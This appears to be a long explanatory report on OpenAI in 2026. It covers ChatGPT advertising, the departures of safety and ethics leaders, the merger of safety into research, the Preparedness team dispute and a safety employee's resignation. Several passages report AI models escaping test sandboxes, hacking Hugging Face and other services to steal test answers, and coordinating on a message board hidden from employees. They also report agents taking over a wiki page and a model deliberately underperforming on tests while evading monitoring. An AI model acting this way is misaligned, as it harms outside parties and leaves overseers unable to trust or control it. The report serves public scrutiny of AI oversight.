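2. Advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and are always separate and clearly labeled.
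3. OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
4. Users can turn off personalization, clear the data used for advertisements, and choose a version of ChatGPT without them.
5. OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

The third principle protects users from advertisers, but Hitzig was more worried about OpenAI. The company can keep every conversation private and still use what it knows to choose an advertisement that works on a vulnerable person.

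The fifth rule comes closest to her concern about engagement, but it covers only time spent using ChatGPT. Someone who opens ChatGPT for one minute every day counts as a daily user but adds very little to the total time. OpenAI could therefore pursue more daily users, as Turley had asked, without breaking the rule.

*Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), which OpenAI published when the test began, states that only logged-in adults in the United States on the free plan or the $8-a-month Go plan would see ads. Free users could avoid them by accepting fewer messages a day. OpenAI would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or who it predicted were under 18. It also would not place ads near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. Advertisers would receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

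Simo had written in January that an advertisement would appear when it was relevant to the user's current conversation. By February OpenAI was also using past chats and past responses to advertisements to choose which ones to show. This did not break a promise, because her fourth principle had mentioned personalization, but from its first day the system used the archive that worried Hitzig.

The rule on sensitive subjects limits where advertisements appear, but OpenAI did not say whether a conversation about depression could affect the advertisement a user later saw beside a recipe. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises the more basic problem of how a language model can reliably recognize a sensitive subject among billions of highly personal questions.

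The Center also doubts that labels are enough. A label shows users which part of the screen is an advertisement, but they cannot check whether training has made the model slightly favor certain products in its ordinary answers. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has trained a model to do this. Miles Brundage wants outside auditors to have access to the company's training methods, and such an auditor could look for this kind of bias.

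### The advertisements since February 2026

PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US* reported that within six weeks the advertising business was earning at a rate of $100 million a year. OpenAI said in March that the ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed them. It expanded the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, then to Britain, Brazil, Japan, Mexico and South Korea.

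By August 31, advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year and advertisements were available in more than 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI was still well short of its target, which Digiday gives as $2.5 billion by the end of 2026. A company behind its target has more reason to relax its limits, which is the pressure Hitzig described.

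The system had also changed by the autumn:

| | At launch in February 2026 | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Labeled advertisements at the bottom of answers | Also large images, and a test of sponsored chatbots |
| Choice of advertisement | The one most relevant to the conversation | An auction among advertisers |
| Information used | Current and past chats, and past responses to advertisements | Also custom audiences; wider ChatGPT activity depends on country and settings |
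| Plans affected | Free and Go | Free and Go |

In *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let users who click on an advertisement chat with a bot sponsored by a business. OpenAI had not hidden its plans, since Simo had mentioned in January that people might soon be able to ask an advertisement questions. But Hitzig had been concerned about what happens when an adaptive, conversational chatbot has something to sell, as a Sponsored Agent openly does. The user at least knows who is paying, which is better than hidden influence over ordinary answers, though a friendly conversation may still be more persuasive than a banner.

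The new image format followed in October. An illustration in OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows it on screen while ChatGPT generates a picture. By then, OpenAI was reaching 1.2 billion people a week.

The change in how the company chooses advertisements may matter more. In February OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system in which a language model infers what a user wants over several messages, and advertisers then compete in an auction. Online auctions often factor in relevance, but they also factor in how much an advertiser will pay. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or aim for a particular result, such as a sale, which gives OpenAI a direct interest in whether the user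 acts.

"Custom audiences" are usually groups that an advertiser defines with its own data, such as a list of past customers. Advertisers can use them without seeing anyone's conversations, so using them is compatible with OpenAI's third principle.

Some of the original limits have held. As OpenAI entered 31 European markets, its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* confirmed that Plus, Pro and Enterprise subscriptions would remain ad-free. OpenAI also still says that ads do not influence answers and that advertisers cannot see private conversations.

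Hitzig's prediction has come partly true. In less than nine months, OpenAI has broadened nearly everything its principles left open, including the format, the targeting and the method of selection. Her stronger claim, that the company would override its own rules, remains unproven, since OpenAI has kept the wording of its principles and has published nothing that shows a breach. In its August announcement, OpenAI still cited those rules as the protection for users and named no outside body with the power to enforce them.

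## The closure of Mission Alignment and the leadership exits of summer 2026

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in early 2026, around the time it began showing advertisements in ChatGPT. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became chief futurist but left the company in July. Johannes Heidecke, Sandhini Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar, who had also led work on safety or ethics, left the same month. Several commercial executives also left that summer, while OpenAI was preparing to list its shares.

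### The Mission Alignment team

Sam Altman announced on September 25, 2024, that Achiam would lead the new team, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and two senior researchers resigned the same day. Brice (2024) reported that Murati wanted "time and space to do my own exploration", and noted that much of OpenAI's old guard had already left. Altman may have hoped that a team devoted to the mission would reassure the remaining staff, or he may have planned the team before he knew Murati was leaving.

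The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission inside and outside the company, partly through policy work. According to *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职*, a Chinese news report (秦, 2026), Achiam worked with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, and other leaders to promote government regulation that fitted the mission. When AGI Readiness closed, Miles Brundage planned to transfer some of its projects to Achiam. Mission Alignment had no formal role in deciding whether to release a model, so its influence depended on whether colleagues listened to it.

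In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team in the preceding weeks and moved the team's seven employees to other teams. OpenAI had about 4,000 staff in 2025, so the team made up less than 0.2% of the company.

OpenAI called the closure a routine reorganization at a fast-moving company. A spokesperson said the team's members were doing similar work in other roles, the news site Data Phoenix reported, but OpenAI did not disclose the roles. Someone who cares about the mission may well achieve more on a product team than in a small separate group that everyone else can ignore, but a new manager and new deadlines may leave little time for the old work. In 2024, Rosie Campbell could not see a place at OpenAI for her research after AGI Readiness closed, which is a reason to doubt that the Mission Alignment staff could continue theirs. Any projects that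 Brundage passed to Achiam had now lost their team twice in about 16 months.

Despite the similar names, Mission Alignment was much closer to AGI Readiness than to superalignment, which did technical research. Some of the press still made the closure sound like the loss of a technical safety group. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment the successor to superalignment, and Gizmodo says it seems to have been.

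### Joshua Achiam

Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, reported that Achiam saw his new role as helping to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The team he had just lost had the same purpose. He was to study the possible risks and benefits of more powerful AI and work with Jason Pruet, a physicist at OpenAI. Data Phoenix found it unclear whether he would have a team.

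Achiam held the post for less than six months. He announced on X, in a message that 秦 dates to July 8, that he would leave on July 24. He had joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017.

Achiam wrote that he had no particular reason for leaving, but that he had been thinking about it for a long time and the moment felt right. He added that the world had now glimpsed part of what the AI companies knew, and that people could also work for the mission outside them. Brundage had said something similar in 2024, but he had also complained about limits on publishing, while Achiam made no complaint about OpenAI.

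The rest of his message was hopeful. He wrote that computers could neither talk nor think when he joined OpenAI, and that they were now solving problems at the frontier of science. He believed that humanity's future depended on every choice people made about AGI and superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. He expected that meeting everyone's basic needs would one day no longer be a problem, and that people would be embarrassed to have set the standard so low. He did not name his next employer, and OpenAI had not named a successor when 秦's report came out.

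The closure of his team five months earlier may have made it easier for him to go, but he said he had been thinking about leaving for a long time and did not blame the closure.

Achiam had a reputation for speaking up about safety. He testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Musk had once called him a jackass in front of colleagues during an argument about AI safety. Several of them, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, thanked him afterward and gave him a golden statue of a donkey, with an inscription telling him always to be a jackass who stood up for safety. Given this history, he seems more likely than most to state a serious objection, though he was still an employee when he wrote his farewell.

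### Johannes Heidecke

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and took over Safety Systems in 2024, when Lilian Weng left. His work covered model alignment, rule-based rewards and tests for dangerous abilities, according to The Next Web.

WIRED reported on July 10, 2026, shortly after Achiam's announcement, that Heidecke was leaving. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary on the change, gives his leaving date as the end of July. The Next Web's article and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* both draw on WIRED's report, and neither includes Heidecke's own account of why he was leaving or where he was going.

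He left as OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment. She became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of Safety Systems and reported to Glaese. OpenAI began looking for a permanent head.

Heidecke might have objected to the merger, lost influence because of it or left for an unrelated reason. Gizmodo jokingly compared OpenAI's safety leaders to the drummers in the spoof rock band Spinal Tap, who never last long. But it acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was using the merger as an excuse to cut back safety procedures and release products faster.

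Commentators disagreed about how many safety leaders OpenAI had lost. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* counted Heidecke as the fifth or sixth to leave in two years, while 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, listed eight people who had left in recent years. Such lists can include people as different as Jan Leike, who said OpenAI put products ahead of safety, and Heidecke, who publicly defended the company's approach to testing in 2025.

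### Why OpenAI merged safety and research

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the merger in a memo to staff quoted by PYMNTS. He wrote that demands on safety were growing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had become much shorter. As a result, he wrote, OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

In a separate statement, Chen said safety work needed an "earlier and more direct role" in important decisions about models, products and launches. A company spokesperson also argued that safety and research decisions depend on each other, because safety staff have to understand what a model can do and researchers have to understand what harm their choices might cause.

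This is a good reason to bring safety staff into a project early. Suppose OpenAI takes four months to train and release a model, and the safety team first sees it two weeks before launch. If the team finds a serious fault, OpenAI may have to choose between a long delay and a quick repair. A team that had worked on the model from the first month could have asked for different training data while that change was still easy to make.

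Two past problems at OpenAI support Chen's case. Safety staff had only about a week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, and engineers later struggled to retrain ChatGPT for adult mode. People who understand both training and safety might have foreseen the latter problem sooner.

OpenAI partly created the problem that Chen's memo describes, because it decides how often to release models and could reduce the pressure on safety staff by releasing them less often. In early August 2026, it announced that it would slow development of Astra, its next major model, to strengthen internal security. By then it had admitted that its models had hacked into another company during a test, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*.

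### The objection about independence

The Next Web reported that critics of the merger think a safety team inside a research organization has less power to delay or block a product than a separate team. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, the safety teams now report to Glaese, and she reports to Chen, whose main responsibility is research.

In the four-month example, suppose the safety team says near the end that the model needs another month of testing. Glaese and Chen have to weigh that request against a schedule they are also responsible for meeting. They may decide fairly and understand the danger better than an outsider would, but a junior tester may hesitate to bring bad news to the people who built the model.

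It is hard to say how much independence the merger removed. Neither The Next Web nor PYMNTS says whom Heidecke reported to before it. The Next Web writes that the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader. It also calls Glaese's title new, but Weng had been vice president of research and safety for her last three months at OpenAI in 2024.

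Heidecke was already running Safety Systems when the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, a description the company disputed. If the report was accurate, commercial pressure had reduced testing time even when OpenAI had a separate head of safety.

The head of Safety Systems had no formal power to stop a release, so the merger did not remove a veto. The Safety Advisory Group still makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders, and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can still block a model. OpenAI also faced some outside checks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, the US government had recently approved its latest model, GPT-5.6, before release.

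But the committee gets most of its information from OpenAI's staff. If research managers tone down a warning before it reaches the directors, the committee may approve a model it would otherwise have stopped. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also gives the head of the safety organization a role in overseeing the rules. If Glaese now has that role, one of the people overseeing the limits on OpenAI's models also helps run the research that produces those models.

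OpenAI could keep the advantages of the merger and answer much of this objection by giving Jain, or her permanent successor, direct access to the nonprofit's committee. Banks do something similar when they place risk staff alongside traders but let the chief risk officer go straight to the board. Public reports on the merger do not mention such an arrangement.

The transition also risked leaving safety staff unsure who was in charge at a bad time. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cited a WIRED report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganization. During the same period, the company found that some of those models had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments used to test them, and hacked other parties' systems. Axios does not claim that the reorganization caused the incidents.

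### Sandhini Agarwal

Agarwal also left in July, after about six years at OpenAI. In its one sentence on her exit, Axios reported that she had previously led AI safety teams there, but not why she left or where she was going.

She was chairing the Safety Advisory Group in April 2025, but if OpenAI kept to the group's one-year terms, she had probably given up the chair by early 2026.

When OpenAI published its second Preparedness Framework that month, Agarwal and Heidecke held the two posts most responsible for overseeing it. Both left in the same month 15 months later. OpenAI still had Dylan Scandinaro, its head of Preparedness, but he had been there for only about five months. (In August OpenAI denied a report that it had disbanded his team.)

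### Chloé Bakalar

Bakalar joined OpenAI as AI ethics lead in August 2025 and left in July 2026. She had spent six years at Meta, where she was chief ethicist and worked on how to apply the company's ethical principles to Facebook and Instagram. She had also held academic posts at Princeton, Temple University and University College London.

The Financial Times reported her exit in August; neither she nor OpenAI announced it. She declined to comment, so her reasons are not public, and the newspaper does not name a new employer. The article's subheading places her departure among several high-profile exits as "safety concerns mount", but the article does not connect her decision to those concerns.

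A person familiar with Bakalar's job told the newspaper that she had been OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and that the company had not replaced her. She worked mainly on ethical ways to develop models, on how people interact with AI, and on whether machines could be conscious. She was at least the second person who had worked on the possible inner lives of AI systems to leave OpenAI, after Campbell, who studied digital sentience and left in 2024.

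An OpenAI spokesperson thanked Bakalar and said that AI ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" at the company, because several research teams consider it as they build models. Bakalar had made a similar argument at a recent conference, saying that an AI developer should never have just one person as its "moral centre" and that ethics was everyone's responsibility, even though leading the work was her job.

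Her argument against leaving ethics to one person makes OpenAI's reply more convincing, but she wasn't arguing that nobody should be in charge of it. Engineers trying to finish a model may not consider whether it encourages people to confide too much in it. An ethicist can make sure somebody does, and can notice when several teams have each assumed that another was dealing with a problem.

OpenAI defended all three 2026 changes in much the same way, saying that Mission Alignment's staff would do similar work elsewhere, that safety belonged inside research, and that ethics belonged to many teams. Its experience with Preparedness gives some reason for caution. In April 2025 OpenAI spread that team's work over several groups, and eight months later it was advertising for one person to take responsibility for that work again.

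### The commercial executives

OpenAI was also replacing much of its business leadership. In April 2026 it lost its product chief, the head of its Sora video generator and the chief technology officer for its enterprise business on the same day, according to The Next Web. It had announced Sora's closure a month earlier.

Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, began medical leave that month, expecting to be away for several weeks. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported that she had relapsed with postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition. She told colleagues she had put off medical tests and new treatments throughout her time at OpenAI to focus on her job. In July she stepped down as Altman's deputy but stayed on as an adviser. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and cofounder, had taken responsibility for products during her leave and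 kept it after she stepped down. A CNBC report cited by PYMNTS called him the new second-in-command.

Two more executives left in August: Brad Lightcap, who had been chief operating officer for four years, and Denise Dresser, a former chief executive of Slack who had been chief revenue officer for less than a year. OpenAI replaced Dresser with Dali Rajic, the president of the cybersecurity company Wiz (Lazarus, 2026, *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures*).

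| | Position | When they left | Reason given publicly | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam | Chief futurist | July 24 | No particular reason; the time felt right | None named when he announced his exit |
| Heidecke | Head of Safety Systems | End of July | None reported | Jain, as interim head |
| Agarwal | Former leader of safety teams | July | None reported | None reported |
| Bakalar | AI ethics lead | July | Declined to comment | None |
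| Simo | Head of applications, later of AGI deployment | July | Illness | Brockman took over her product work |
| Lightcap | Former chief operating officer | Announced in August | None reported | None reported |
| Dresser | Chief revenue officer | Announced in August | None reported | Rajic |

OpenAI announced in early June that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. Altman had suggested the listing might happen in 2027, and it could reportedly value the company at $1 trillion. Soon after the filing, 42 state attorneys general began investigating OpenAI and demanded information about its advertising, user data and internal policies.

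Axios concluded in August that the recent changes had more to do with strategy than with the constant movement of staff between AI companies. Brockman wanted leaders who could help OpenAI overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses, according to a person familiar with the matter. At a July roundtable, he said he had focused on computing power and building models the year before, but was now focused on the "compute-powered economy". Another anonymous source told Axios that people saw the departures as a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership".

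Strategy plausibly explains Dresser's exit, because OpenAI had an experienced sales executive ready to replace her. It also fits the exit of Sora's head, who left soon after the company dropped the product. It does not explain the exit of Simo, who left because she was ill. The remark about underperformance is harder to assess, because Axios does not say which people the source meant. A company preparing to sell shares would also much rather investors saw the exits as a cleanup than as a loss of talent.

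Applying these explanations to the safety and ethics staff requires more guesswork. Axios places the exits of the chief futurist and the heads of safety and ethics in the same week as Lightcap's. But Achiam had announced his a month earlier, WIRED had reported Heidecke's in July, and Bakalar had already left. No source in these reports describes any of the three, or Agarwal, as underperforming. Heidecke's departure is the easiest to connect with a strategy because OpenAI was reorganizing his teams when he left, but that does not show whether he or the company wanted the change.

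The commercial exits make it less likely that OpenAI was singling out its safety staff that summer. At least six business and product leaders left or gave up their posts between April and August, compared with four people from safety, ethics and the former Mission Alignment team. But a company that lacks a strong head of safety may not find out until something goes badly wrong, whereas the lack of a good head of sales usually shows up quite soon in lower revenue.

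## The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, the month it merged safety with research. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. The two accounts disagreed mainly about whether the people doing preparedness work still formed a team.

The report drew attention because of an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, broke out of a closed environment during a cybersecurity test. They reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the test answers. The models also hacked four other services, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training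 for two weeks*. OpenAI staff later said that the company's AI agents had cooperated for months beforehand, leaving notes on a message board that employees did not know about.

### What each side said

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. OpenAI did not name these leaders.

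In both accounts, specialists are in charge of separate subjects. Nobody disputes that Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired in February to lead the team, had stopped leading it. The Next Web reported that he had stayed at the company to work on the implications of self-improving AI. Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

In its corrected article, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for the first version and said it understood Scandinaro's move to be the only change to the team. In that case, the Preparedness staff had lost their leader but still worked together, whereas the Financial Times's account would mean they now worked in several groups that also had other duties.

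The Next Web considers this second arrangement undisputed, but OpenAI said only who the research leaders reported to, not which teams they worked in. Engadget gave no source for its understanding, and the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by August 18.

A comment by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, fits the newspaper's account slightly better. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes him as promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", which seems to describe a broader change than one man moving jobs. But Brockman may have been talking about the wider merger of safety and research in July.

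Whether or not it disbanded the team, OpenAI had changed its mind about having a separate head of Preparedness. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, describes the head of Preparedness and the head of Safety Systems as separate officials who can each propose changes to the rules. By August, Jain seems to have been doing both jobs. This made little practical difference to the document, because several other executives could still propose changes. But only seven months after advertising the Preparedness job, OpenAI had nobody in it and named no successor when it replied to the press.

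### One risk finding under each design

Suppose a tester discovers, two months before a planned release, that a model can escape its sandbox through a flaw nobody knew about.

OpenAI set up Preparedness as a single team in 2023. *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, a recruitment notice from that year, described it as the main team for testing, forecasting and assessing catastrophic risks. In a single team, the tester works alongside the people who test the model's biological and research abilities. The head of the team hears that the model escaped its sandbox and asks whether the biology tests ran in the same kind of sandbox. If they did, the model might have tampered with them, and the team may need to run them again before reporting any results.

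With separate subject leaders, the tester reports the flaw to the cybersecurity leader. If that leader works beside the engineers who build the sandboxes, they might fix it the same day. The biology leader may not hear about the flaw until later, or may hear only that someone has fixed it. Jain is the first person responsible for all three subjects, and she also runs the rest of Safety Systems.

The finding then follows the same path under both designs. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in 2025, it goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for deeper tests, and then to the chief executive for a decision. The board and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can still stop the release.

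Neither a head of Preparedness nor a subject leader can delay a release alone. Choosing one structure or the other mostly affects how quickly someone fixes a fault and how complete a warning is when it reaches people who can act on it.

OpenAI gave its staff a stronger role in stopping training. Under rules it announced on August 18, automated monitors must alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, Forlini reported. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or test. The rules do not give them a veto over the release of a finished model.

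### Specialists beside engineers, or one group

In favor of OpenAI's new arrangement, The Next Web argues that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues send warnings and then forget about them. It adds that many security organizations have moved their specialists into the teams that build systems.

The July incident supports this argument. OpenAI told reporters that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the "highest risk workloads". A specialist who worked every day with the people running those tests might have noticed the agents' message board sooner than someone who saw only the results. The incident took place before the end of July, while Scandinaro was still in charge and when everyone agrees the Preparedness team existed.

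People had argued about whether OpenAI was following its own rules even when it had a single team. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. Safety experts said the company had left out protections against the model itself misbehaving, which they thought the framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only if the model could also work alone for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do. After the July incident, Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the models involved clearly could work alone for long periods, and asked where the safeguards were.

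The best argument for a single group is that dangers can combine. OpenAI warned in its framework that a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. A leader responsible only for biology may judge biology tests expertly but not know that the model has learned to cheat on them.

In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that when testers pushed its next major model, Astra, to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. OpenAI saw this mostly when it had told the model to do this, and found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting safety restrictions overall. Even so, everyone who relies on a low test score needs to know about the result, whatever their subject.

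A single team is also easier to hold responsible. The Next Web argues that regulators, reporters and employees could blame the old team for a bad decision, whereas OpenAI has not identified the people who now make these judgments.

OpenAI could have had both advantages by placing its specialists beside engineers and keeping a full-time head of Preparedness to combine their findings. Jain can also combine them, but she has many other responsibilities.

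### How OpenAI applied the framework to Astra

Within about a week of the reported closure, OpenAI had to make the kind of decision it had created the Preparedness team for.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 6 | Concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra |
| August 7 | Announced this, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls |
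| August 18 | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical, and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The testing seems to have worked. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its first conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of test results. It then kept testing. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws, but it might already have seen some of them, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found and exploited unknown flaws in both.

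The company also paused parts of its AI development over safety for the first time, according to Forlini, and accepted new controls that it expected to add an average of 20% to the computing power needed for some of its training.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model only until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the work that fell short of its new controls and continued some smaller-scale work. This arguably complies, because OpenAI listed several safeguards on August 7. But it had not published a standard for Critical models in advance, so it set the standard while deciding whether Astra met it.

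In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but the new version was still unfinished on August 19, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Some critics thought OpenAI should have used the Critical rating earlier. Johnson and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Nolan in July that at least one of the models that hacked Hugging Face seemed to have reached that level. Johnson admitted that the definition left room for dispute, because it requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels".

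OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating. In August it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and in September it said Astra was the first model it had rated Critical. Astra had no part in the July incident, so the unreleased model that helped hack Hugging Face had not received a Critical rating. OpenAI did not explain why in either announcement.

The incident also makes it hard to tell how much of August's caution came from the framework, because any company whose software had just broken into five other services would have had good reason to be careful, with or without a Preparedness team. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company introduced strict controls after the incident to fix the weaknesses it had exposed, then strengthened them when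 it realized that Astra might be Critical.

OpenAI approved the release partly because of much better test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with prohibited hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a simulation based on the July incident, with its production safeguards turned off. Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

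The events of August are good evidence that OpenAI could still find a serious danger and act on it quickly. They are weaker evidence for the new arrangement, because the company had written the thresholds and presumably developed many of the tests before Scandinaro moved. OpenAI also did not say in its August 7 and September 1 announcements who made the decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how much the subject leaders, Jain or the Safety Advisory Group contributed.

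### What happened afterward

The Next Web suggested judging the new arrangement by whether OpenAI announced its next pause itself or someone else discovered it. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on the same day that The Next Web added the company's denial to its article. But Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, and that the company had not disclosed this before it became public in early September.

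The Next Web, Engadget and CTech identified no one who left OpenAI because of the change to Preparedness. Johannes Heidecke and Joshua Achiam also left in late July, but news of both exits had come out earlier that month. CTech reported that staff described frustration and burnout after many departures and reorganizations. One anonymous person, speaking about the company as a whole, told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball".

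OpenAI's later statements put more emphasis on checks that do not depend on one internal team. In September Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, argued that policies like the Preparedness Framework should become mandatory, with auditors, governments and international bodies to enforce them. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. The company was still working on a framework for doing so.

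In November OpenAI began letting four outside groups (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include discussions with employees, so the assessors may be able to ask who now combines the separate risk findings.

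## David Robinson's resignation and his case against trial and error

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, explained his resignation in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. In his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear. He thought this practice had become too dangerous to use with the models OpenAI was now building.

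### His job at OpenAI

Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and called himself "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He also helped draft the current Preparedness Framework, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese article that summarizes the essay at length, says he led the drafting.

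Robinson had been a visiting scientist at Cornell and had taught at Apple University, Apple's internal training school. He is not a programmer or a data scientist. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, the journalist Josh Marshall described Robinson's team as a link between the people who built the models and the informed public.

Marshall was commenting on an interview Robinson gave to Ezra Klein of The New York Times after resigning. Robinson told Klein that when he joined OpenAI in 2023, he doubted both the grandest promises about AI and the predictions of doom. Three years later, he could no longer be sure that the warnings of catastrophe were wrong. Marshall found him more credible because he came from neither Silicon Valley nor the groups best known for such warnings. But Marshall suspected that nobody could spend three years at a company without absorbing some of its assumptions.

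Robinson is more of an authority on OpenAI's safety testing than on what a future model might be able to do. To write a safety report, his team had to collect results from the people who tested for each kind of risk, so he could see whether the testers had enough time and what experience they had.

On September 10, Robinson was still advertising on X for an editor to work on safety transparency. He may have decided to leave after that, or he may have wanted the work to continue without him.

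The day before the essay came out, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article on Robinson's exit, OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and the trust their work required. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's exit.

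### Why he thinks trial and error no longer works

Robinson accepted that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error". But he wrote that the approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these were getting bigger as systems became more capable. His argument has four steps:

1. A company that finds problems by running its systems, and then repairs them, will have some failures, because that is how it discovers what to repair.
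2. A more capable system can do more damage when it fails.
3. Eventually a failure may do damage that nobody can undo.
4. Before a company builds systems that powerful, it must therefore be able to prevent such failures.

The first two steps do not prove that the danger is growing, since a company that learns from its mistakes should make fewer of them. If a company has ten serious failures one year, each doing $1 million of damage, and five the next year, each doing $10 million, the total damage rises from $10 million to $50 million. If the damage per failure had risen only to $1.5 million, the total would have fallen to $7.5 million. The danger grows only if failures become more harmful faster than they become less frequent, and a few recent incidents are not enough to settle whether that is happening.

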